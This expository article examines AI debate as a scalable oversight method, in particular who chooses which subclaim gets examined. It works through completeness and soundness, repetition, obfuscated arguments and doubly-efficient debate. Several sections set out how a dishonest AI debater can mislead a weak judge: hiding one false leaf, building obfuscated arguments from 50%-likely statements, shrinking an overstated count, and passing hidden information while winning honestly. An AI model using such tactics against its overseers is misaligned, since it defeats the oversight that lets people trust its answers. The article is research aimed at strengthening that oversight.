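# Who should choose which subclaim to examine when an AI debate narrows down

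## How a debate narrows to one subclaim

AI debate is a method of supervising AI systems in which two of them argue about the answer to a question and a judge, either a person or a weaker, trusted model, decides which has won. Researchers consider debate a technique for scalable oversight. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), this field studies whether a limited overseer with far fewer resources can evaluate and steer a more capable system.

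Developers train AI models partly by rewarding outputs that human evaluators approve of, which works only if the evaluators can tell good work from bad. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of trials with human debaters at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, compares the problem to hiring a physicist to answer physics questions and setting the pay by how good the answers look to a layperson. This rewards lazy and incorrect answers that look good. If a second physicist is paid to find fault with the first, the layperson can wait until the two experts have reduced their disagreement to something small, and judge that.

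*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate about software could narrow. One AI submits a pull request, a large set of proposed changes to a program, and a second AI reviews it. The reviewer says that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI traces the function on that input to show that the value is right. The reviewer disputes one step of the trace, a call to a library (ready-made code that the program uses), and says that the library does not behave as the first AI claims. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version. A person can then settle the matter by looking up a version number, without having read the pull request.

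In a recursive debate, each new round examines one smaller claim from the round before.

### The proposal of 2018

The idea of AI debate comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). In its basic game, two agents see a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human then reads the exchange and picks the winner. One agent's gain is the other's loss, and the agents learn by playing against copies of themselves. The scheme depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical question to be tested in each setting.

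"AI safety via debate" illustrates this with a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska. Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind. The debaters follow one line of argument instead of listing everything that bears on the choice, such as Bali's beaches or Alaska's pleasant summers. A debater who abandons that line halfway to propose Hawaii loses, because Bali was already a sufficient answer to Alaska.

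The paper proves that debate between idealised debaters can in principle settle a very large class of problems called PSPACE. It also reports one experiment, on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture. With six random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. Irving and colleagues then had two agents that could see the whole picture each commit to a digit, one truthfully and one falsely, and take turns revealing pixels to the judge. The honest agent won on 88.9% of the pictures. Part of that gain came from the judge having only two digits to compare. When the liar did not have to commit to a digit and won if the judge chose any of the nine wrong digits, the honest agent still won 74.4% of the time.

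Tests with current language models have given mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares debate with two simpler ways of grading a stronger model's answers and finds in favour of debate. In one comparison from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.85% to 90.40% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.26% to 78.95%, though the drop could be due to chance (p = .068). These results are for debate as a whole and don't isolate the step that sends the argument down one line and leaves the others unexamined. A simple arithmetic problem can show how that step works.

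### Eight primes or nine

There are eight prime numbers up to 20: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. In an example that Barnes and colleagues use to explain their rules, a dishonest debater says that there are nine, and an honest debater says eight. The party that defends the main claim and divides it into smaller ones is the claimant, and the party that disputes the claimant's answer is the challenger. Here the claimant happens to be the liar. In another debate the claimant could be telling the truth and the challenger making trouble. (The OpenAI rules were more symmetrical than this, since both debaters put forward arguments and both raised objections, but the side that says nine is the one to follow.)

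To support the figure of nine, the claimant says that there are five primes up to 10 and four from 11 to 20. Each of these subclaims, together with everything the claimant might later say to support it, is a branch. The judge can see that five and four make nine without knowing any primes. From the addition, the judge can conclude only that if both subclaims are true, the main claim is true, and that if the main claim is false, at least one subclaim is false. A rule for how the truth of the subclaims settles the claim above them is called an aggregation rule.

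The challenger objects to the count for the lower half, arguing that there are four primes up to 10, not five. The debate then moves to that dispute and drops the upper half.

In the next round the claimant, who is the dishonest debater, must defend five primes up to 10 in the same way. It says there are two primes between 5 and 10, which leaves three up to 5. Before objecting, the honest challenger asks what "between 5 and 10" means. If the range includes 5, the count of two is right, because 5 and 7 are both prime, but 5 is then counted in both halves and they no longer add up to the correct total. The claimant settles on numbers greater than 5 and no greater than 10. The two ranges now fit together, but the second contains only one prime, 7, so the challenger objects that the count of two is false.

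The debate narrows once more, to the range from 6 to 10, and stops there because the judge can check five numbers unaided. A claim small enough for the judge to decide directly is called a leaf. Only 7 is prime in this range, so the claimant loses the round and therefore the whole debate. The judge has rejected the answer nine without checking any number above 10.

How many times a debate must narrow depends on what the judge can check. Irving and colleagues had already used prime counting in 2018, with a judge who could add, subtract and test one number for primality. In their version, Alice states the count for the whole range and for its lower half, Bob says which half contains the lie, and they keep halving the range until a single number remains. This takes thirty rounds for numbers up to about a billion.

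Both versions use the strictest aggregation rule, under which every subclaim must be true. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) give an example with a looser rule in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. An AI doing social science research defends a statistical assumption by claiming that most published papers in the area support it. Each subclaim is that a particular paper is correct and supports the assumption, and the main claim stands if a majority of the subclaims are true. All parties agree on the rule before the debate begins. Under a majority rule, one false subclaim may not change the outcome. If the claimant says that 66 of 99 papers support the assumption, 17 of those must be bad before the majority is lost, but if it says 50, one bad paper is enough.

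### Why the debate follows a single path

The debate about primes examined only part of the argument for nine. If the claimant had also divided the upper half, say at 15, the complete argument would have had four leaves.

| Range | Claimant's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 3 (2, 3, 5) |
| 6 to 10 | 2 | 1 (7) |
| 11 to 15 | 2 | 2 (11, 13) |
| 16 to 20 | 2 | 2 (17, 19) |
| Total | 9 | 8 |

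A judge could check all four leaves, but the number of leaves grows quickly with the size of the argument. If the claimant divides every claim into q subclaims at each of d levels, the tree has q^d leaves, and a protocol that visits every leaf needs q^d judgments, as Li and colleagues point out. Ten subclaims at each of six levels make a million leaves, which would take a judge almost two years to check at one minute each, working nonstop. A debate that follows one path through the same tree has six rounds and ends with one judgment. The claimant also does less work, because it writes ten subclaims in each round, sixty in all, instead of the more than a million in the full tree.

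Debate does not strictly need recursion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a 2024 design in which the debaters instead write out the entire argument in a form that a human could check. For the pull request, the debaters would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as a significant sacrifice, probably because the full argument has a million leaves.

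Debates in the 2018 paper are short because they follow one sub-argument at a time instead of branching into all of them. Irving and colleagues say that most long arguments are long because they cover many sub-arguments. Even a single long chain of steps can be arranged as a shallow tree. The claimant states where things stand at the halfway point, and the debate continues into one of the halves. If no step involves chance, about twenty halvings reduce a simulation of a million steps to a single step.

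Irving and colleagues argue that a judge can treat a single path as evidence about the whole tree when strong opponents have chosen it, much as an amateur can estimate which of two Go professionals is better by watching them play one game. Beth Barnes, one of the researchers on the OpenAI trials, gave a similar account on the podcast AXRP (2021). In her account, one debater has a tree in mind, and the other searches it for a flawed leaf. If the search ends at a sound leaf, the listener can be confident about the whole tree.

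Both arguments assume that somebody steered the debate towards the flaw. If the debate about primes had gone into the upper half instead, the judge would have found no error, because the claimant's count of four primes from 11 to 20 is correct, and so are the two counts below it. The judge would have ended by correctly confirming that there are two primes from 16 to 20, and the claimant would have won with the wrong answer of nine.

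### Where the choice arises

Dividing the claim, picking the next branch and giving the final verdict are three separate jobs. One party can do two of them, but a protocol doesn't have to combine them. In the 2018 counting game, Alice divides the range, Bob picks the half, and the judge tests the last number. A designer could take the choice of half away from Bob without changing the claim, the tree or the judge, and the debate could then end at a different leaf with a different winner.

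Choosing a branch is also separate from objecting to one, even when the challenger does both. Under the OpenAI rules, a debater could raise several objections to the other side's argument, and the other side conceded or contested each one. More than one contested objection could remain, but the next round could cover only one. Barnes and colleagues write that "we choose" which one, and add that their rules do not define how.

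A protocol's selection rule determines who chooses the next subclaim. The challenger can choose, as in the 2018 counting game. The suspect, the party that the protocol treats as possibly dishonest whether or not it is, can also choose. Barnes and colleagues provisionally used this rule in their trials, where they knew which debater was lying because they had assigned the role. In the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the claimant chooses among its own subclaims after its opponent has assigned a probability to each. The judge can choose, either by a rule fixed in advance or after looking at the dispute. The choice can also be random. In the design of Li and colleagues, the challenger draws the next branch at random, with odds calculated from the aggregation rule and the claimant's answers.

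## How to test a selection rule

The liar in the debate about primes lost only because the debate went into the half that contained its error. A designer therefore needs to know how a selection rule performs with both honest and lying claimants. Completeness means that an honest claimant with a true claim can win whatever the other side does. Soundness means that a claimant with a false claim loses, with a stated probability, whatever the claimant does.

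A selection rule has to keep the judge from rejecting honest claimants and from accepting liars' claims, without requiring more work than the claimant, the challenger and the judge can manage. It is easy to prevent just one of these errors, since a judge can accept every claim to avoid the first or reject every claim to avoid the second.

### An argument with 64 leaves

Suppose a claimant divides its claim into four subclaims, divides each of those into four, and divides each of the resulting subclaims into four again. The full tree has 84 subclaims, 64 of which are leaves. Each claim is true only if all four subclaims directly below it are true.

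If the claimant is honest, all 64 leaves are true. If it is lying, exactly one leaf is false, which makes one subclaim false at each level above it, and the rest of the tree is true. Each debate reaches a single leaf after three choices, and the judge decides that leaf without error. The claimant writes twelve subclaims per debate.

### Exact definitions

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) sets a probability limit for each property. An honest claimant with a true claim must win against any challenger with probability at least c, which is above one half. A claimant with a false claim can win against an honest challenger with probability at most s, which is below one half. Both limits must hold even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing time. Neither limit applies to a debate between two dishonest parties.

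In the 64-leaf example, the selection rules differ only in s. Under every rule, c is 1 because a hostile challenger has no false leaf to steer towards.

Other papers use different thresholds, so "sound" means little unless the threshold is stated. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses the textbook definition for a single prover with no opponent, in which an honest prover always wins and a dishonest one wins with probability at most δ. The version of debate in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* requires an honest claimant to win only two times in three.

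A liar who cannot win may still be able to keep the debate from ending. *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (Gezer, 2026) distinguishes weak error, which includes only false claims that the judge accepts, from strong error, which also includes debates that never finish. Strong error is the better measure for a human judge, who gets no answer from an endless debate. The 64-leaf debate always stops after three choices, but a protocol that allows unlimited clarifications might never end.

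*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* measures resource use by the honest debater's computing time, the judge's time, and the number of questions on which the judge consults a person. The last number measures the human labour needed for training. The debaters also need to know what people would say, but they predict it from what they have already learned, so only the judge's questions go to a real person.

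*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's work more finely, by counting the bits the judge must read. In one of its protocols, the first debater writes down the result of every step in a computation, and the second points to a wrong step. The judge reads the pointer, the result at that step and the two values that went into it. For a computation of a million simple logical steps, this is about 23 bits. In the 64-leaf tree, each choice among four branches takes two bits, so the three choices that identify a leaf take six.

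These figures assume debaters with unlimited computing power. They show that a judge can check an error with little work once somebody has pointed to it, but finding the error may still take a lot of work.

### Every branch, some branch, or the average

Who picks the branch determines what must be true for the honest side to win. The table gives the result for a lying claimant in the 64-leaf example.

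| Who chooses | When the liar loses | Chance that the liar loses one debate |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger who knows the flaw | Some branch is false | 100% |
| Challenger who knows nothing | Some branch is false and the challenger guesses it | 1.6% |
| Claimant | Every branch that it could choose is false | 0% |
| Chance, with equal odds | The draw lands on the false branch each time | 1.6% |
| Judge who is right 70% of the time per level | The judge picks the false branch each time | 34% |

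If the challenger chooses, an honest claimant must be able to defend every branch, because a hostile challenger can pick any of them. A lying claimant loses if the challenger finds a false branch. Suppose the debate has three levels, with four subclaims at each, and only one leaf is false. A challenger who knows where the flaw is always reaches it and wins. One who knows nothing has a 1 in 4 chance of choosing correctly at each level, and so reaches the false leaf with probability 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4, or 1 in 64.

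Under this rule, s can therefore be anything from 0 to 63/64, depending on what the challenger knows. A challenger who doesn't know which leaf is false could check the leaves before the debate, and would find the false one after 32 or 33 checks on average. That is feasible with 64 leaves but not with a million. In an obfuscated argument, both sides know that a flaw exists but neither can find it.

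If the suspect chooses, the honest side must win on every branch the suspect could pick. In the example, a lying claimant can pick any of three true branches at the top of the tree. Everything below a true branch is also true, so the claimant never loses and s is 1.

The result reverses under an aggregation rule that makes a claim true if any one of its subclaims is true. All four subclaims of a false claim are then false, as are all 64 leaves, so the liar loses whichever branch is examined. But an honest claimant may have only one true branch, and a hostile challenger would avoid it, so the claimant must choose or completeness fails.

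A second protocol in *Debate is efficient with your time* applies this logic to a computation that mixes the two kinds of step. At each step, the debater who needs only one input to make their case chooses which input to examine. When all inputs must be true for the result to be true, the debater who says the result is false points to a false input. When one true input is enough, the debater who says the result is true points to that input.

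If the subclaim is chosen at random, the honest side must win often enough on average. *Random Debaters and the Hardness of Approximating Stochastic Functions*, by Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, gives this requirement alongside the one for a strategic opponent. Against a strategic opponent, a false claim is safe to debate if, whatever the claimant's strategy, there is at least one line of debate on which the judge will probably reject it. Against an opponent who moves at random, the judge's chance of accepting the claim must be low when averaged over all lines. The 64-leaf tree fully meets the requirement for a strategic opponent but fails the one for a random opponent, because 63 of its 64 lines end in the liar's favour.

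*Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) surveys a result that games against a strategic opponent and games against a random one can settle exactly the same class of problems, PSPACE. This holds even if a truthful player must win at least two-thirds of the time and an untruthful one at most one-third. But the result guarantees only that some game with a random opponent exists for each problem. That game may look quite different from the strategic one, so the result doesn't show that a designer can replace the challenger with random selection and keep the same tree.

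The equivalence also depends on having a full mathematical description of the problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out that it fails if the computation includes calls to a black box, which is how they model human judgment. According to Chen and colleagues, the 2018 theorem about two competing debaters still holds with such calls. This is a reason to keep a strategic challenger in the protocol when the question depends on human judgment.

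If the judge chooses, an honest claimant must again be able to defend any branch, and the liar loses if the judge recognises the false branch at every level. The judge can't recover from a mistake, because nothing below a true branch is false. In a debate with three levels, a judge who is right 70% of the time at each level reaches the false leaf with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. To reach it 95% of the time, the judge would have to be right about 98% of the time at each level. With ten levels, a judge who is right 70% of the time would reach it in fewer than 3% of debates.

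### Repeating the debate

The standard way to lower s is to run the protocol many times. Chen and colleagues run σ copies at once to reduce a constant error to 2^-σ, which multiplies the computation and communication by about σ. If a liar survives half of all runs, its chance of surviving five in a row is about 3%.

The same method is inefficient in the 64-leaf tree. A liar survives n independent random runs with probability (63/64)^n, which first falls below 5% at n = 191. Reading all 64 leaves would take the judge a third of the work and give certainty, while the 191 runs would visit only about 61 different leaves.

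The judge could skip leaves it has already seen and reach a 95% chance of finding the false leaf after 61 leaves. This works only if the claimant must use the same tree in every run. A claimant that can rebuild its argument between runs could move the false leaf to a place the judge has already checked. Drawing from all 64 leaves each time keeps the chance of finding it at 1 in 64 per run, even if the claimant moves it.

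Without outside knowledge of where the flaw is likely to be, a cleverer way of choosing leaves would not greatly reduce the number the judge must check. Li and colleagues prove a limit for any checker that sees the whole tree but can learn whether a leaf is true only by asking the judge. When a claim is true only if all its subclaims are, the sensitivity of each step (how easily a few wrong subclaims can overturn the claim above them) equals the number of branches, here 4. Over three levels this multiplies to 64. By their formula, a checker that is right 95% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, must ask about at least 90% of that number, or 58 leaves.

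The judge also has to combine the results of repeated runs into one verdict. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* takes the majority outcome, which works because c is above one half and s is below it. In the example, the liar wins 63 out of 64 random runs, so a majority vote would accept the false claim. To catch the liar, the judge would have to reject the claim after a single loss, which is fair only if an honest claimant never loses by mistake.

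Each run must also end before the next can begin. In Gezer's design, a judge with very little memory follows a long computation through the claimant's reports and secretly checks one of the several readings given at each step. If the claimant lies about a different reading, the debate could continue forever from the false report, and the judge would never get another chance to check. Gezer solves this by letting the challenger concede the round so that the judge can start again with a new secret choice.

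### What the example leaves out

The judge in the example makes no errors at the leaf, but even small errors would change the results a great deal. Suppose the judge gives the wrong answer on 1% of leaves, independently each time. Over 191 runs, an honest claimant would then have an 85% chance of losing at least once, so a rule that rejects a claim after one loss would reject most true claims. Counting losses instead helps only a little, because an honest claimant would lose about two runs and a liar about five.

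Repetition works much better if the challenger knows where the flaw is. In that case, if the judge is wrong on 10% of leaves, c is 0.9 and s is 0.1, and the majority verdict of three runs is right 97% of the time.

The debate protocol in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* handles noisy human judgment by having the judge sample the disputed step many times and average the results. The number of samples doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it does depend on a constant K, which limits how much small changes in the judgments along the way can affect the final answer. For K = 1, the formula gives at least 19 million samples. The proof only needs this number to be fixed, so a practical version might need far fewer.

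A bigger problem is that the calculation treats repeated answers to the same question as independent. Someone who misreads a leaf once will probably misread it again. Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing the question or asking several people, which should help if the mistakes differ.

False objections are also harmless in the example, because when a dishonest challenger attacks a true leaf, the judge sees that the leaf is true and the claimant wins. With a real judge, the challenger might make a true leaf look false or, if the judge chooses the branch, steer the judge towards the one that is hardest to explain. The value of c would then depend partly on how persuasive the challenger is. The risk continues after training. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras propose trusting a deployed model's answer without asking a person, as long as the challenger points to no flaw, so a challenger that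 objects falsely could block good answers.

The example is hard on random selection because a single false leaf overturns the whole claim. Under a majority rule, a liar may have to hide many false leaves, which would make a random draw more likely to find one.

Finally, completeness and soundness concern only the verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* shows that a debater can win honestly and still choose its statements to pass on information about something else. The amount of information passed on this way can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A party that chooses the branch has another way to decide what the judge sees.

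### Winning against any opponent or against a known one

A promise that the honest side can win may mean that for every fixed liar there is a challenger who wins, or that a single challenger beats every liar. Suppose one level of the tree has four branches, the liar chooses where to hide the false one, and the challenger names a branch. If the liar always uses branch 3, the challenger wins by naming branch 3, and the same is true of the other three hiding places, so the first meaning holds. The second fails because no single choice of branch beats all four liars.

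A guarantee that depends on knowing the opponent's strategy applies to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player (the leader) commits to a strategy and the other (the follower) sees it and picks the best reply. The leader chooses the strategy that does best against such replies. A claimant who must commit to one hiding place for a flaw will always lose by lying, so it does better to tell the truth. But the follower sees only the strategy, not the outcome of any random choice it involves. If the liar commits to hiding the flaw at random, the follower's best reply finds it only one time in four.

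A dominant strategy does at least as well as any alternative, whatever the opponent does. The honest claimant in the 64-leaf example has one, because it wins every debate by stating true subclaims. It is less clear whether the challenger has one. Naming one of the four branches at random wins a quarter of the time against every liar, but naming branch 3 does better against a liar who always hides the flaw there. Over eleven independent runs, the random challenger has a more than 95% chance of finding the flaw at least once, so no other strategy could do much better. Li and colleagues use the term in roughly this sense when they call honesty a dominant strategy for both debaters in their protocol.

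The difference matters when developers train the debaters. A challenger trained against one version of the claimant may learn that the flaw is usually in branch 3. If the claimant then learns to put the flaw in branch 2, the challenger has to learn again. Li and colleagues say that training towards a dominant strategy is much more stable in practice, though they report no training experiment. This is plausible because a strategy that works against every opponent doesn't have to change when the opponent does.

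The prover-estimator protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues has a Stackelberg guarantee, because they construct the honest challenger by playing repeatedly against a claimant whose strategy is already fixed. Its soundness guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. An average error of 2% over a thousand questions could mean a small risk on each, or twenty questions on which the liar always wins. Li and colleagues prove their bound for each question separately, so a liar can't concentrate its successes on the few questions that matter most.

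## Letting the challenger choose

In the standard form of recursive debate, the challenger picks which subclaim to examine. When a claim depends on all its subclaims being true, a false claim always has at least one false subclaim, so an able challenger can lead the debate from one false claim to the next until it reaches a false leaf. If the claimant is honest, every leaf is true, whichever subclaims the challenger picks.

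This argument needs a challenger who can recognise the false subclaim at every level. The best-known theorem about debate simply assumes such a challenger.

### What unlimited debaters can settle

PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. One example is whether the first player can force a win in Go with a limit on the number of turns. Another is the outcome of a physical simulation that runs for exponentially many steps, as long as the system can be described briefly at every step.

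Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that debate can decide every problem in PSPACE with a polynomial-time judge, whose work grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. They built up to this result by adding one statement at a time. In the table, q is the question, H is the judge's verdict, ∃ means "there exists" and ∀ means "for all".

| Form of the debate | What makes the answer "yes" | Class of problems |
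|---|---|---|
| The judge answers alone | H(q) | P |
| The claimant makes one statement | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| The challenger replies to it | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| The number of turns grows polynomially with the question | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

The claimant needs only one good statement on each turn, so its turns appear as "there exists". That statement must hold up against every possible reply, so the challenger's turns appear as "for all". The proof then uses a textbook theorem that every problem in PSPACE can be written in the alternating form in the last row.

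The halving method for simulations shows why the theorem holds. A computer with S bits of memory has about 2^S possible states, so it either finishes within about 2^S steps or loops forever. Each "there exists" in the formula corresponds to the claimant stating what the memory contains at a midpoint, and each "for all" corresponds to the challenger choosing a half. After about S rounds, only one step remains, and the judge checks it. With 1,000 bits of memory, the computation could run for 2^1000 steps, but the debate would take only about 1,000 rounds.

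The mathematics is older than AI debate. Li and colleagues trace the idea of all-powerful provers convincing a polynomial-time verifier back to 1981 work by Chandra and colleagues. Barnes and colleagues explain that ordinary debate can't solve problems outside PSPACE, because a computer can work out who wins by trying every line of play in turn, which takes only as much memory as one transcript.

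The theorem limits the judge's time but not the debaters'. The challenger may have to know the correct state after 2^999 steps to name the wrong half of a 2^1000-step computation. Counting primes raises the same difficulty. The best method Irving and colleagues knew of took about 2^(n/2) steps to count the primes up to n bits long. That is about 10^30 steps for 200-bit numbers, although the debate would take only 200 rounds.

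Irving and colleagues offered the theorem as an analogy and did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) calls it "tempting" to conclude that a human could supervise models that solve PSPACE problems, and argues that oversight research should focus on what models can learn.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes an earlier hope that real debaters might still do well enough, because trained models would develop clever shortcuts for problems that are enormous when written in human terms. With such shortcuts, a challenger could find the flaw in a huge argument without reading all of it. Barnes and Christiano came to think this hope was too optimistic.

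### Flaws that neither side can find

The OpenAI researchers ran into the problem in a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. Beth Barnes, who was playing both debaters, believed that without friction the water had to squirt equally far from both pipes, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also use Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but she couldn't say where.

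In an obfuscated argument, a few bad steps are enough to make the conclusion false, but the argument is too large to find them by random search. So the honest challenger can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

**Factoring a large number.** RSA-2048 is a published 2,048-bit number that is the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that a number like this isn't prime without finding its factors, and the example assumes that neither debater knows them. The question is whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors, apart from the number itself. The liar says it has none and offers two subclaims:

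1. There is no prime factor below X.
2. There is no prime factor above X.

The liar picks X so that the two subclaims seem about equally likely to be true. The honest challenger knows that at least one is false. If it could reliably tell which, it could factor the number by repeating the question on smaller and smaller ranges until only a factor was left. So it has to guess. After twenty halvings there are about a million ranges, and at most two of them contain a factor. A challenger who guesses each time has at best about a 1 in 500,000 chance of ending in a range that contains one, and that range is still far too long to search.

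The liar can use the same complaint against an honest argument. The honest debater says a test shows the number is composite, and supports the test with a lemma and a proof that the lemma makes the test reliable. The liar replies that one of these two steps must be wrong, but that it doesn't know which.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the honest debater could probably persuade the judge that checking a short proof is much easier than factoring. If nobody finds a mistake in the proof, that is good evidence that it has none, whereas failing to find a factor is weak evidence that there isn't one. A reader of their post also asked why the judge couldn't check every step of the honest argument.

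Barnes and Christiano also give a construction in formal logic that works for any false claim F. The liar picks an unrelated statement A that both sides think is 50% likely to be true. It then claims that A is true and that A implies F, which together would prove F. Since F is false, "A implies F" is true only when A is false, so exactly one of the two subclaims is false and neither debater knows which.

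The liar can divide each subclaim again in the same way, using new statements B and C that are also 50% likely:

- **1.1:** B implies A.
- **1.2:** "B implies A" implies A.
- **2.1:** C implies "A implies F".
- **2.2:** "C implies 'A implies F'" implies "A implies F".

The first pair supports A, and the second pair supports "A implies F". Exactly one of the four is false.

| Truth of the unknown statements | False subclaim | Probability |
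|---|---|---|
| A false, B true | 1.1 | 25% |
| A false, B false | 1.2 | 25% |
| A true, C true | 2.1 | 25% |
| A true, C false | 2.2 | 25% |

After ten rounds the tree would have 1,024 leaves, only one of them false, and each would be equally likely to be the false one. The debate follows one path, so the liar needs only one new uncertain statement per round, not the whole tree. The liar also doesn't need to know where the flaw is, so reading its thoughts wouldn't help the challenger.

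Barnes and colleagues describe a counting problem in which the lie is a count that is slightly too high, and the lie shrinks at every level. The debaters can count exactly in small blocks. For larger ranges they have only a rule of thumb, which is right on average but not exact. However, they happen to know the true total for one large range.

Suppose the range contains 1,024 small blocks and the true total is 50,000, but the liar says 50,016. Its rule of thumb gives 25,103 for one half and 24,893 for the other. These add up to 49,996, which is 20 short of the total it needs, so it adds 10 to each and claims 25,113 and 24,903. The two claims are now too high by 8 on average. The challenger can't count a half exactly, so it picks one at random, and the liar divides that half in the same way.

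The average error falls to 4, then 2, then 1, and by the tenth halving it is 1/64. Counts are whole numbers, so if the rule of thumb is accurate, about 16 of the 1,024 blocks are too high by one and the rest are right. A challenger who guesses reaches a bad block about 1.6% of the time. A larger lie would be easier to catch. If the liar overstated the total by 512, about half the blocks would be wrong and a guesser would catch the lie about half the time.

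According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the opponent of an obfuscated argument can do no better than guess at random. Against such an argument, letting the challenger choose the subclaim is no better than picking one at random.

### What the physics debates showed

Barnes and Christiano wanted to know whether such arguments also exist outside mathematics. They had been holding debates on short, tricky physics problems, such as ones about a melting iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every one of these problems. They saw no easy way to find the flaws without going through every step. At the early branches it was unclear which half of the tree contained the mistake.

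Their general method is similar to the logical construction but less exact. The liar looks for a subclaim that would probably be true if its answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim must also sound like something an honest debater would say and be strong enough to help support the answer. After many repetitions, the liar either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to prove almost anything.

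Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step, so a judge who distrusts all such arguments will reject some honest ones. One honest argument in the physics debates had about 30 steps with less than half of the tree written out. At the leaves, the debaters never disagreed by more than about 100% against 96%, so the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano thought it was probably unreasonable to expect this. If 30 independent steps are each 99% certain, the chance that all are right is about 74%.

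They also considered whether a liar could be detected by its use of an argument that wasn't its real reason for believing the answer. But honest experts also use such arguments, because an expert may see the answer at once from long experience and then have to build a much longer argument for a layperson without that experience.

To the judge, both cases look like a complicated argument in which one debater says a flaw is unlikely and the other says there must be one somewhere. Every step the judge checks in an honest argument is right, and so is almost every step in an obfuscated one. Suppose the judge starts out undecided about an argument with 1,024 leaves, one of which is false if the claimant is lying. After checking 100 different leaves and finding them all true, the judge should still think there is about a 47% chance that the claimant is lying.

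Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only when random checking would be enough to find its flaws. The argument must be small, or robust enough that its conclusion is false only if many steps are wrong. In complexity theory terms, debaters with polynomial computing time can establish answers only to problems in a class called MA. For these problems, one side can write out a full proof of manageable length, which an efficient checker can verify, using random numbers if needed.

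Barnes and Christiano describe particular arguments from these debates but don't report how often the arguments fooled judges. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the answer was that nobody had tested this systematically. The debates therefore show that people can build obfuscated arguments about ordinary physics, but not how often a trained model would do so.

To get around the problem, one reader of Barnes and Christiano's post proposed that the honest debater start a new debate about whether the other side's argument is obfuscated. The reply was that this is the obvious next step, but the honest debater's reasons may be hard to defend. For example, someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that an approach is needlessly messy but be unable to prove it to a layperson.

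Another reader suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments at the start, in language the judge can follow, and then quote from each other's texts. If a passage had no support, the honest debater could point to it. The reply was that this would work and was close to how debate would probably run in practice. But this approach restricts debate to arguments short enough to write out in full.

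Five years later, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) set out how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe. Part of that argument is that training gives nearly the same result as a full debate would. The sketch named obfuscated arguments as the main way this could fail.

### Writing out every step

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2023, makes the second reader's suggestion precise. It is "doubly efficient" because both the honest debater and the judge can do their parts in reasonable time.

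The simplest version works much like the million-step protocol in *Debate is efficient with your time*. All parties first agree on a procedure for answering the question. The claimant then writes down the result of every step, predicting what a person would say for the steps that call for human judgment. The challenger points to one result that it says is wrong, and the judge asks a person at most one question to decide the debate.

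The challenger still chooses what to examine, but it makes one choice among all the steps instead of a series of choices among large subclaims. This avoids obfuscation because every step is small enough for the challenger to check. If the result is false, at least one step doesn't follow from the steps before it, and the challenger can find that step by running the procedure itself. This works even if the liar has unlimited computing time. If the procedure has T steps, the challenger needs time proportional to T log T, only slightly more than the procedure itself takes.

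Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras show that the old halving method also works under this condition. Unlike in 2018, the whole computation is short enough for the challenger to run. Choosing between halves is therefore safe as long as the challenger can work out which half is wrong.

Human judgment adds a complication because people don't always give the same answer. Irving and colleagues warned in 2018 that their method for checking simulations failed when the steps involved chance. A liar could pick a plausible but lucky outcome at every step and end with a result that would almost never happen.

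The 2023 protocol prevents this. At each uncertain step, the claimant states the probability that the answer is yes. Each debater then picks a random number between 0 and 1 without knowing the other's. They add the two numbers, subtract 1 if the sum is more than 1, and record a yes if the result is no higher than the stated probability. As long as one debater's number is random, the result is random too, so the liar can't choose the outcome. The challenger can stop at any step and dispute the stated probability.

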